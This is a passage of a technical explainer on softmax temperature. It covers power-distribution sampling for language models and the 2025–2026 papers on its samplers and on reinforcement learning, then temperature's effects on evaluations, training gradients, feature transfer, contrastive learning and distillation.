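Sampling token by token at T = 0.5 squares the probabilities of the possible first tokens and rescales them to sum to 1. The probability of A then falls from 0.4 to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31.

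The alternative is to apply the temperature to whole texts. If p(y) is the probability of a complete text y, the power distribution is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

This is an ordinary softmax with temperature T, with all possible texts as the classes and log p(y) as the logits. At T = 0.5 the text with A gets a weight of 0.16 and the three texts with B get 0.04 each, so A's share is 0.16/0.28 = 0.57. As T falls, the two methods move in opposite directions:

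| T | Share of A, token by token | Share of A, power distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| near 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two methods differ because the power distribution divides by one sum for all texts, while token-by-token sampling divides by a new sum at every position. At T = 0.5, the sum for the second token is 1 after A and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 after B. Dividing by 1/3 triples the probability of every text that starts with B, relative to texts that start with A. In general, token-by-token sampling favours openings after which the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens.

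*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which sampling from the power distribution is more accurate than sampling token by token at a low temperature. A model answers "2 + 2" by planning (probability 0.4) or guessing (0.6). Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%, so the model is right 71% of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.25, token-by-token sampling guesses even more often and is right 74% of the time, while the power distribution is right 86% of the time. The power distribution does better here because the most likely text is correct. If that text were wrong, the power distribution would make the error more common.

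### Lowering the temperature can raise the entropy

For a single softmax, entropy never rises as T falls. Mattei and Loureiro show that the entropy of a whole text can rise as T falls, even when the text has only two tokens, each 0 or 1. In their example, the first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second token is 1 with probability 0.51 if the first was 1, and 0.01 if the first was 0.

The entropy of the whole text is the entropy of the first token plus the average entropy of the second. With natural logarithms, it comes to:

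| T | Probability that the first token is 1 | Entropy of first token | Average entropy of second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.693 | 0.381 | 1.074 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.692 | 0.361 | 1.053 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.378 | 1.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.674 | 0.403 | 1.077 |
| 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.619 | 0.427 | 1.046 |

Between T = 1 and T = 0.5, the total falls mainly because the second token becomes almost certain after a 0. Further cooling makes a 1 more common as the first token, and a 1 leads to the uncertain second token. The total therefore rises again, and at T = 0.1 it is slightly higher than at T = 1. Only then does it fall towards zero. (Mattei and Loureiro's written explanation swaps the roles of 0 and 1.)

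As T approaches 0, token-by-token sampling converges to the text 1 followed by 1, which has an original probability of 0.26, whereas the power distribution converges to 0 followed by 0, which has an original probability of 0.49. The power distribution's entropy falls steadily as T decreases because it is a single softmax over whole texts.

Nobody has yet shown how often real language models behave like this. Mattei and Loureiro see a possible link to a 2024 finding by Peeperkorn and colleagues that temperature correlates only weakly with the creativity of generated text.

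### Sampling from the power distribution

Computing the power distribution's denominator is hopeless for real texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of only ten tokens. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, avoided the sum by using the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a method from 1953 that needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities. They set T = 0.25, which raises each text's probability to the fourth power, and generated text in blocks of 192 tokens:

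1. Write the next block token by token at T = 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Keep the new version with probability min(1, r), and otherwise go back to the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then move on to the next block.

The ratio in step 3 is

$$r = \frac{p(\text{new})^{1/T}}{p(\text{old})^{1/T}} \cdot \frac{q(\text{old})}{q(\text{new})}$$

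where q is the probability that the rewriting step produces a given version. The second fraction corrects for the fact that rewriting favours some texts over others.

In the example with A and B at T = 0.5, suppose the current text starts with B and the rewrite starts with A. The first fraction is 0.16/0.04 = 4 and the second is 0.23/0.31 = 0.75, so r = 3 and the algorithm always accepts the change. For a change from A to B, r = 1/3, so it accepts one time in three. The algorithm therefore leaves B in 31% of the steps that begin there and leaves A in 23% of the steps that begin there. In the long run it spends 57% of its time on A, as it should.

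Karan and Du compared this with reinforcement learning on three models of four to seven billion parameters. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each problem and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It trained on competition mathematics. The tests were MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The table gives the percentage of right answers:

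| Model and test | T = 1 | T = 0.25, token by token | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
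| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Without any training, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics for the Qwen models. But sampling at a low temperature already gave 60% to 80% of the improvement on MATH500, with almost no extra computation. Some of the other gaps are small for tests of this size. For example, power sampling's 3.6-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval for Qwen2.5-Math-7B amounts to six problems. Its 60-point lead for Phi-3.5-mini probably reflects a bad training run, since GRPO left that model worse at programming than before.

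Karan and Du calculate that all this rewriting makes their method generate 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The slowdown can be even larger, because each rewrite can't start until the previous one finishes. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, measured slowdowns of 10 to 43 times.

### Faster samplers

Three groups made the method faster or more accurate in 2026. Ji and colleagues proved that the power distribution's probability for the next token v is proportional to

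$$p(v)^{1/T}\,\zeta(v), \qquad \zeta(v) = \sum_{\text{continuations } c} p(c \mid v)^{1/T}$$

The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling, and ζ corrects it to account for possible continuations. In the example at T = 0.5, ζ is 1 for A and 1/3 for B, which changes their weights from 0.16 and 0.36 to 0.16 and 0.12. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ by generating eight trial continuations for each of the eight best candidates. On the slowest task they timed, this took 0.22 minutes per question instead of 2.5.

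Azizi and colleagues avoid looking ahead. They generate 64 texts in parallel at temperature T and give each one a weight. After every token, they raise each next-token probability to the power 1/T and multiply the text's weight by the sum, which is large when the model was confident. In the example, each text that starts with A ends up with three times the weight of each text that starts with B, which again gives A a share of 57%. When a few texts hold most of the weight, the algorithm copies those and drops the others. They prove that T is the best temperature for generating the texts, in the sense that the change in weight at each step then doesn't depend on which token the model drew. Their method took between 0.8 and 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling.

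In *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) kept Karan and Du's algorithm but changed where it rewrites. A random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, where rewriting changes only details. Their version more often rewrites from positions where the entropy of the next token has just jumped, since the model may be choosing between approaches there. To test this, they rewrote mathematics solutions 16 times from each of several positions. The share of distinct final answers was 63% after large jumps in entropy and 47% elsewhere.

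Each group reported MATH500 scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Paper | T = 1 | T = 0.25, token by token | Karan and Du's method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 70.8 |
| Azizi and colleagues | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 35.9 | 62.3 | 67.4 | 71.9 |

All the new methods beat sampling at an ordinary low temperature by eight to ten points. Comparisons between papers are less reliable, because even the scores at T = 1 differ. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, scores 21.3% on HumanEval in Karan and Du's paper, 40.5% in Zhou and colleagues' and 51.8% in Azizi and colleagues'.

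### Do the samplers reach their target?

Metropolis-Hastings and the weighted method both sample exactly from the power distribution if they run for long enough. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that with realistic amounts of compute, none of these samplers comes close to that distribution, and that they work as a search for likely texts.

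They found that in Karan and Du's method, the first fraction in r dominates the second when T is low, so the algorithm accepts a rewrite almost only if it is more likely than the old version. It then gets stuck, even over 400 steps. In the weighted method, 64 texts were statistically equivalent to only about eight independent ones after 64 tokens, and the final 64 had only six distinct beginnings among them. The likelihoods of the resulting texts hardly changed with T, although those of texts drawn from the power distribution would. In the method that uses trial continuations, the continuations' probabilities differ by such large factors that the estimate of ζ depends almost entirely on the most likely one.

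If the gains come from search, a cruder search should also produce them. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 texts in parallel at T = 0.25 and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most likely and copied them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on MATH500 with this method, compared with 70.6% with the weighted method and 63.1% with plain low-temperature sampling.

They then tested whether matching the power distribution would help by fine-tuning models to match it directly. This changes the weights, but it allowed them to measure how close they got. The results were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% at a low temperature and 76.9% with the weighted method. Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6%, below the 46.6% it reached with the weighted method. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B began giving answers too short to be useful.

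The collapse follows from the definition, because a text's probability is a product over its tokens, which makes any particular long text very unlikely. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a text of 10 tokens is about 13,000 times as probable as one of 100 tokens, and raising both probabilities to the fourth power increases the ratio to about 3 × 10¹⁶. Karan and Du's answers were longer than the base model's, averaging 679 tokens compared with 600, which may be another sign that their sampler did not reach its target distribution.

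The strongest evidence on the other side comes from comparisons with Best-of-N, which writes N complete texts and picks the most likely one. Zhou and colleagues gave it about as many tokens as their own method used, on two models and three tests. Their method scored higher in all six cases when Best-of-N sampled at T = 1, and in five of six at a low temperature. Azizi and colleagues' method beat Best-of-64 in all six of their comparisons, for example by 71.5% to 67.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B. Zhou and colleagues prove that the number of steps their sampler needs grows with the number of decisions in a text, which may be far smaller than the number of tokens. The proof assumes a simplified model in which all lines of reasoning are about equally likely.

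These results conflict less than they seem to. Talwar and colleagues also found that plain Best-of-N fell short on MATH500 with the base model, at 67.2%, and caught up only when it could drop weak texts during generation. So selecting during generation does seem to beat selecting at the end, and the gains in accuracy look real. But the usual explanation for them, that the samplers draw from the power distribution, looks wrong. Beating Best-of-N doesn't show that a sampler does this, and the direct measurements suggest that most don't.

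### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Karan and Du's results support the popular view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already give. They do so even if the method doesn't reach the power distribution, because any method that gets close to GRPO using only the base model's probabilities shows that the base model could already produce most of the GRPO-trained model's right answers.

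"Sharpening" is a loose word for this, however. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from the base model. If r(y) is the reward for text y, the ideal result of such training is

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Talwar and colleagues used this formula for their fine-tuning, since a reward of λ(1/T − 1) log p(y) gives exactly the power distribution. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones can also reverse which of two texts is more likely, which no temperature on whole texts can do. Suppose a wrong text has a probability of 0.3 and a right one 0.1. The power distribution at T = 0.25 makes the wrong text 81 times as likely as the right one. Training on correctness with λ = 0.25 multiplies the right text's probability relative to the wrong one's by e⁴, about 55, which makes the right text about 18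 times as likely. Reinforcement learning still can't raise a text's probability from zero.

A common test of the sharpening view is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In several studies, reinforcement learning raised pass@1, but the base model matched or overtook the trained model at large k. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, but the base model solved more problems within 64 attempts. The paper calls this result decisive, which is too strong for a test of 30 problems.

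Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, has much better evidence, from 20 published models trained with reinforcement learning. Yang sampled eight answers per problem from each model and from its base, and split the change in accuracy into three parts:

- **Finishing** is giving an answer before the token limit. It made up 82% of the change under limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. On the problems where trained models gained this way at the lower limit, their bases rose from 44% to 80% when given about 64,000 tokens, past the trained models' 68%.
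- **Reliability** is being right more often among finished answers. It was the larger part in 14 of the 16 models whose bases already finished nearly all their answers.
- **Reach** is solving problems that the base got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse. It added at most 2.1 points on any of the four sets of problems.

Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a base model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. Yang therefore rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and found that just 3.5% were still solved only by the trained model.

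Some evidence also counts against the sharpening view. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's sample includes ProRL v2, a model from that line of work, and its whole gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing its answers. But all 20 models in the sample started from bases that had already learned to reason at length, and none had more than 32 billion parameters. For models like these, reinforcement learning seems mostly to bring out existing abilities. The results are much weaker evidence about far larger training runs.

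Models already trained with reinforcement learning may benefit less from a low temperature. Ji and colleagues found that T = 0.25 lowered DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's MATH500 score from 49.2% to 41.2%, while their own sampler raised it slightly, from 49.2% to 50.2%.

### The same weights, but different inputs

Like temperature applied to a trained classifier, sampling temperature and power samplers don't change a language model's weights or the features it computes from a given input. But each sampled token becomes part of the next input, so two runs that draw different tokens have different inputs, and therefore different features, from that point on.

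When a model writes freely at two temperatures, its activations differ mostly because the texts differ. To test for any other difference, a researcher can feed the model the same text at both temperatures.

### Temperature in evaluations

Since T changes the text, it can also change a model's test scores. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured this effect for four models on programming, mathematics and questions about what story characters believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2.

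At T = 0 the model always gives the same answer, so its success rate on a question is either 1 or 0. On nearly every question, a rate that started at 1 fell as T rose, and a rate that started at 0 rose to a single peak and then fell. Harder questions tended to have a narrower range of good temperatures.

The best temperature therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows. Suppose a test has one easy question and one hard one:

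| | T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, easy question | 1 | 0.8 |
| Success rate, hard question | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average score, one attempt | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Average score, best of ten attempts | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The lower temperature does better with one attempt but much worse with ten. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mix of temperatures for each number of attempts. This mix beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts, but most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit each number of attempts.

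Temperature has much less effect on some tests. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 for four models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that most models did worse on engineering tasks as T rose from 0 to 1, but two Gemma 4 models hardly changed and a model that reasoned before answering improved.

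Temperature can also affect whether a model finishes its answer. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model whose weights had been compressed to two bits each. At T = 0, 29% of its answers got stuck in loops and 26% ran into the token limit. At T = 0.6, these figures fell to 18% and 13%. Scores are therefore hard to compare without knowing the temperature, number of attempts and token limit used for each.

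## Temperature in the training loss

A temperature in the training loss can change the features a network learns, unlike a temperature applied to a finished classifier. The reason isn't obvious, because the last layer can cancel any training temperature by scaling its weights. For example, a network trained at T = 2 could double those weights and produce the same probabilities as the original weights would at T = 1.

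It matters because training moves the weights in many small steps, and T changes the steps.

### The gradient at different temperatures

At each step, training computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate η sets how far they move. For one photograph, the gradient of the NLL with respect to the logit of class i is

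$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \frac{p_i - y_i}{T}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A negative gradient means that training raises the logit. For the logits (2, 1, 0), the gradients for cat, dog and fox are:

| T | If the photograph shows a cat | If it shows a dog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (−0.27, 0.23, 0.03) | (1.73, −1.77, 0.03) |
| 1 | (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09) | (0.67, −0.76, 0.09) |
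| 2 | (−0.25, 0.15, 0.09) | (0.25, −0.35, 0.09) |
| 10 | (−0.06, 0.03, 0.03) | (0.04, −0.07, 0.03) |

A low temperature makes the steps for misclassified photographs very large and also changes their direction. For a photograph of a cat, training at T = 0.5 lowers the score for dog 7.4 times as strongly as the score for fox, while training at T = 10 lowers both almost equally. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, describe this as a choice between concentrating on the most confusing class and learning about all the wrong classes evenly.

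### Why a high temperature changes the features more

The table compares temperatures at the same logits. If the last layer has already grown to cancel T, the probabilities are the same at every temperature, but the next training step still depends on the temperature.

Compare the running example at T = 1 with a second network that uses T = 2 and has doubled the last layer's weights W. Both give the cat photograph the same probabilities. One training step on the last layer changes each scaled logit $z_i/T$ by

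$$\frac{\eta\,(y_i - p_i)\,\|h\|^2}{T^2}$$

where $\|h\|^2$ is the sum of the squared features, here 1² + 2² = 5. One factor of T comes from the gradient and the other from dividing the new logits by T. The second network's last layer therefore learns at a quarter of the speed. Its features don't slow down, because the gradient reaches them through the last layer's weights, and doubling those weights makes up for the division by T.

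With η = 0.1, and treating the features as if training could adjust them directly, one step raises cat's scaled lead over dog by these amounts:

| T, with W multiplied by T | Through the last layer | Through the features | Features' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.085 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.085 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.085 | 97% |

So a network that cancels its temperature makes the same predictions for now, but it does more of its learning in the features.

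In *Temperature check*, Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020) worked out a more general version for whole networks. Early in training, the weights have barely moved, so a small change to any weight has a nearly fixed effect on the logits, and the network behaves like a linear model. During this phase, two networks with the same initial scaled logits learn in the same way if they have the same effective learning rate, η/T².

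Two timescales follow from this. Let $\|Z_0\|$ be the overall size of the scaled logits at the start. Then, up to constants that don't depend much on T,

$$\text{steps until the logits move} \propto \frac{\|Z_0\|\,T^2}{\eta}, \qquad \text{steps until the linear phase ends} \propto \frac{T}{\eta}$$

If T rises from 1 to 10 while η and the initial scaled logits stay the same, the network takes 100 times as many steps to change its predictions noticeably, but only ten times as many to leave the linear phase, in which it behaves like a linear model with fixed features. The raw logits have to move ten times as far to produce the same change in the probabilities, which takes larger changes to the weights, so the features have changed by the time the network has learned much. At a low temperature, the network can learn much of the task before it leaves the linear phase.

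In practice, engineers would adjust η for each temperature. When Agarwala and colleagues tried many learning rates on CIFAR-10, the best one grew in proportion to T. With η scaled this way, the linear phase lasts about equally long at every temperature, but the first noticeable learning takes T times as long, so high-temperature training starts slowly even when η is well tuned.

### Effects on test accuracy

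The best training temperature in these experiments was often far from 1, and it depended heavily on the type of network:

| Data and network | Best T | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet without batch normalisation | about 100 | nearly as accurate as with batch normalisation |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet with batch normalisation | about 0.1 | the best network overall |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 with batch normalisation | 3.3 | 77.37%, compared with 76.51% at T = 1 |
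| Film reviews, recurrent network | about 1 on average | some single runs did better at a higher T |

On ImageNet, the gain was slightly larger than the one from label smoothing, which reached 77.17% by mixing each label with the uniform distribution. A ResNet-50 without normalisation gained nothing from a temperature above 1. The theory doesn't predict the best T, so Agarwala and colleagues recommend trying values from 0.1 to 100.

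Very high temperatures made training unstable. Above T = 100, the CIFAR-10 networks without batch normalisation had low average accuracy over ten random starts because some runs failed, but the best runs were very good. Someone who can train several times and keep the best run might accept this instability.

T apparently did not help by preventing overconfidence. The scaled logits ended up at about the same size whatever the temperature, except in networks that started with very large logits and did badly. The other networks had therefore largely cancelled T by the end of training, yet their test accuracy differed, so the difference must come from what happened during training.

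### Choosing a training temperature

Xuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch at a range of temperatures and tested it at T = 1:

| T | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.1% | 70.4% | 54.5% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 74.6% | 62.9% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 78.2% | 64.7% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 78.3% | 63.6% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 77.1% | 61.5% |

All these runs used a learning rate of 0.1, so the effective learning rate at T = 0.1 was 100 times the one at T = 1. This may explain the poor results in the first row, and why they conflict with those of the wide ResNet that did best at about that temperature. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01, T = 50 still beat 0.5 and 1, though all three did worse than at the higher learning rate. The learning rate probably isn't the whole explanation, but two learning rates are too few to be sure. A vision transformer pretrained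 on a large image collection scored between 98.0% and 98.5% on CIFAR-10 at every temperature.

A formula would save the search. Hasegawa and Sakai (2025), in *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification*, propose

$$T = 0.72\sqrt{M} - 4.7$$

where M is the number of features. This gives T = 12 for 512 features and T = 28 for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. They also add batch normalisation just before the last layer, so that the features have about the same scale in every network.

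They reason that a logit is a sum of M terms, so its typical size grows like √M. This is incomplete because the usual starting weights already shrink as M grows. The formula for one training step suggests a better reason. After batch normalisation, $\|h\|^2$ is about M, so the last layer's effective step is proportional to ηM/T². Making T proportional to √M keeps that step the same for any number of features. This would also explain why adding the normalisation layer without raising T lowered accuracy, especially in wide networks.

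The two constants in the formula were fitted to experiments, and a second version adds corrections for the number of classes and the difficulty of the task. With the second version, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch averaged 72.2% over eight datasets, compared with 63.6% for an ordinary network at T = 1. When the network started from ImageNet weights, the average rose only from 85.5% to 86.9%, and the simpler formula lowered it to 83.6%.

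The formula also failed badly in some cases. On photographs of skin lesions, the corrected formula cut the accuracy of the network trained from scratch from 76.2% to 69.3%. One vision transformer scored 5.0%, then 53.6% after Hasegawa and Sakai changed its learning rate, which again shows how closely temperature and learning rate are linked. In fine-tuning, label smoothing shrank the gain from 1.9 points to 0.3 on the five datasets they tested with it. The sign of the difficulty correction also depends on whether the formula includes the number of classes. The formula therefore seems useful as a starting point for a search, but not as a general rule.

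### Class separation and transfer

The last layer can cancel T only if the logits are unbounded. *CHOQOLATE*, a 2026 paper, uses a classifier whose logits always lie between 0 and 1. With ten classes and T = 1, its confidence could never exceed e/(e + 9) = 0.23, however long it trained, so useful temperatures are well below 1.

Cosine softmax has a similar limit. It replaces each logit with the cosine of the angle between the features and the class's weights, which lies between −1 and 1, and divides that by T. (It also adds a constant for each class, omitted below.) If the right class's cosine is 0.1 higher than that of each of 999 other classes, the confidence is 0.96 at T = 0.01 but only 0.003 at T = 0.08. To reach 0.96 at the higher temperature, the lead must be 0.8. The features of each class must then line up closely with that class's weights and point well away from the others, so a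 high temperature forces the network to separate its classes.

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses. To measure how well the features transferred, they trained linear probes on the frozen features for eight other datasets. Compared with ordinary softmax at T = 1, a well-tuned cosine softmax raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.9%, but its features gave lower accuracy on all eight other datasets. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 36.7% on car models and from 74.6% to 62.0% on types of food.

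To find out whether temperature was responsible, they varied T within the cosine softmax:

| T | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars | Food | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.24 | 62.9% | 73.4% | 91.7% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.36 | 58.5% | 72.1% | 92.2% |
| 0.03 | 77.5% | 0.48 | 51.8% | 69.1% | 92.3% |
| 0.05 | 77.6% | 0.63 | 38.6% | 62.8% | 91.0% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.77 | 25.7% | 53.7% | 89.3% |

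Class separation is one minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between any two images. It is 0 if classes overlap completely and 1 if every image in a class has features pointing the same way. The lowest temperature gave ImageNet accuracy 2.7 points below the best one, but it gave the best features for seven of the eight other datasets. As T rose above 0.04, ImageNet accuracy stopped improving while the features kept getting worse for other tasks.

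At T = 0.02, the cosine softmax closely matched ordinary softmax in ImageNet accuracy, class separation (0.36 and 0.35) and accuracy on cars (58.5% and 60.3%). Using cosines therefore did little harm by itself, and most of the harm came from the higher temperature. Training became unstable below T = 0.05, so Kornblith and colleagues multiplied the loss by T to offset the 1/T in the gradient. The trend from 0.05 upwards also held without this adjustment.

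Better separation can hurt on a new task because a network that gives all sports cars nearly the same features has discarded the details that distinguish one model from another. This doesn't matter on ImageNet if "sports car" is a single class there, but it does when the new task is to name the car's model. The pets dataset fits this explanation. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, and it was the only dataset on which the lowest temperature didn't do best. Separated features also did better when the researchers discarded the last layer and relearned the ImageNet classes from 40,000 images.

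The damage was mostly near the output. All nine losses produced much the same features in the first two-thirds of the layers, according to a measure of similarity between networks. Fine-tuning, which continues training all the weights on the new task, changes the later layers most, and it removed most of the difference. Both the ordinary and the cosine network then reached 91.3% on cars. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, the cosine network still did worse, with 56.9% against 63.4% for the ordinary network. The training temperature therefore matters most to people who use a network's features without retraining it.

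Xuan and colleagues' ordinary softmax networks also formed tighter clusters when trained at higher temperatures. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) links small initial logits, which act like a high temperature, to features that span fewer directions.

### Temperature in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The software makes altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and the network learns to match copies of the same photograph. In effect, every photograph is its own class. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of photograph i and those of a copy of photograph j, the loss is

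$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/T}}$$

The similarities can't exceed 1, so the network can't cancel T here either.

Training pulls the matching pair together and pushes all the other photographs, called negatives, away. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, show that each negative's share of the push is a softmax over the negatives at temperature T. Take a photograph of a cat and three negatives, which are another cat with a similarity of 0.8, a dog with 0.5 and a truck with 0:

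| T | Other cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 26% | 5% |
| 1 | 46% | 34% | 21% |

At a low temperature, the loss mainly pushes away the most similar negative. This spreads the features evenly and makes near-duplicates easy to tell apart, but for a photograph of a cat, the most similar negative is often another cat, which should stay close. A high temperature lets similar photographs stay close but doesn't separate different ones as well.

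Wang and Liu tested this with linear probes. The table shows the accuracy, and for CIFAR-100 also the average similarity between photographs of the same class:

| T | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes | Same-class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 79.8% | 51.8% | 71.5% | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 83.3% | 56.4% | 75.1% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 82.2% | 48.3% | 63.6% | 0.34 |

The best temperatures were 0.2 or 0.3. In the limit of infinite temperature, where the loss pushes all negatives away equally, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 39.3%. It rose to 55.7% when the loss used only the 4,095 most similar photographs as negatives, still pushing them equally. So a moderate temperature seems to help mainly by focusing the loss on similar negatives, which can also be done in other ways.

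The lowest temperature gave the most transferable features in the ImageNet experiment but not in Wang and Liu's contrastive experiments. One reason is that a classifier trained with labels never pushes two images of cats apart, so a low T only allows their features to differ, whereas contrastive learning treats the second cat as a negative and pushes it away. The tests also differ, since Wang and Liu's probes used the same datasets as the training, while the ImageNet networks were tested on new ones.

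The same loss trains models that match images with captions. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) connects a low temperature to a known flaw in these models, in which image and caption features form two separate groups. As T approaches zero, the loss vanishes once every image is even slightly closer to its own caption than to the others, so nothing then pulls the two groups together.

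Recent methods replace the single shared temperature. *TeMo* (2026) starts with one value and adjusts it for each pair according to how similar its two members are. *MM-TS* (2026) changes T during training and gives examples individual temperatures, to improve features for data in which some subjects are much rarer than others.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small network, the student, learns to imitate a large one, the teacher. A good teacher is usually very confident, which hides much of what it has learned. Suppose its logits for a cat photograph are 10 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". At T = 1 the probabilities are about (0.993, 0.007, 0.00005), so the student would learn little more than "cat". At T = 5 they are about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), so the student can also learn that this cat looks more like a dog than a fox.

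Hinton and colleagues divided the student's logits by the same T as the teacher's during training. If the two softened distributions match, the logits also match, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the softmax, so the student agrees with the teacher when both use T = 1. If only the teacher used T = 5, a student that matched it would learn the logits (2, 1, 0) and classify the photograph with a confidence of 0.67 instead of 0.993.

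Let v be the teacher's logits, z the student's, and p and q their softened probabilities. The gradient on each of the student's logits is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. At a high temperature, $e^{z_i/T}$ is close to $1 + z_i/T$. If both sets of logits average zero, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{q_i - p_i}{T} \approx \frac{z_i - v_i}{K\,T^2}$$

so the student simply learns to copy the teacher's logits. One factor of T comes from dividing the student's logits, and the other from the two distributions becoming more alike as they flatten.

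Students usually learn from the true labels as well, through a second loss at T = 1 that doesn't shrink. Hinton and colleagues therefore multiplied the distillation loss by T². Subtracting the average from the teacher's logits gives (5, 0, −5). If the student's are (3, 0, −3), the gradient on "cat" is:

| T | Gradient | Multiplied by T² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.043 | −0.04 |
| 5 | −0.025 | −0.62 |
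| 10 | −0.0070 | −0.70 |
| 20 | −0.0017 | −0.70 |

The T² factor keeps the balance between the teacher and the labels almost unchanged when T rises from 5 to 20. Without it, the teacher's influence would become about 14 times weaker relative to the labels. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) still describes this weighting as the convention.

The temperature applied to the teacher's output affects the student's weights, because T determines the targets and the targets determine the gradients that reach every layer of the student. The teacher's own weights stay frozen.

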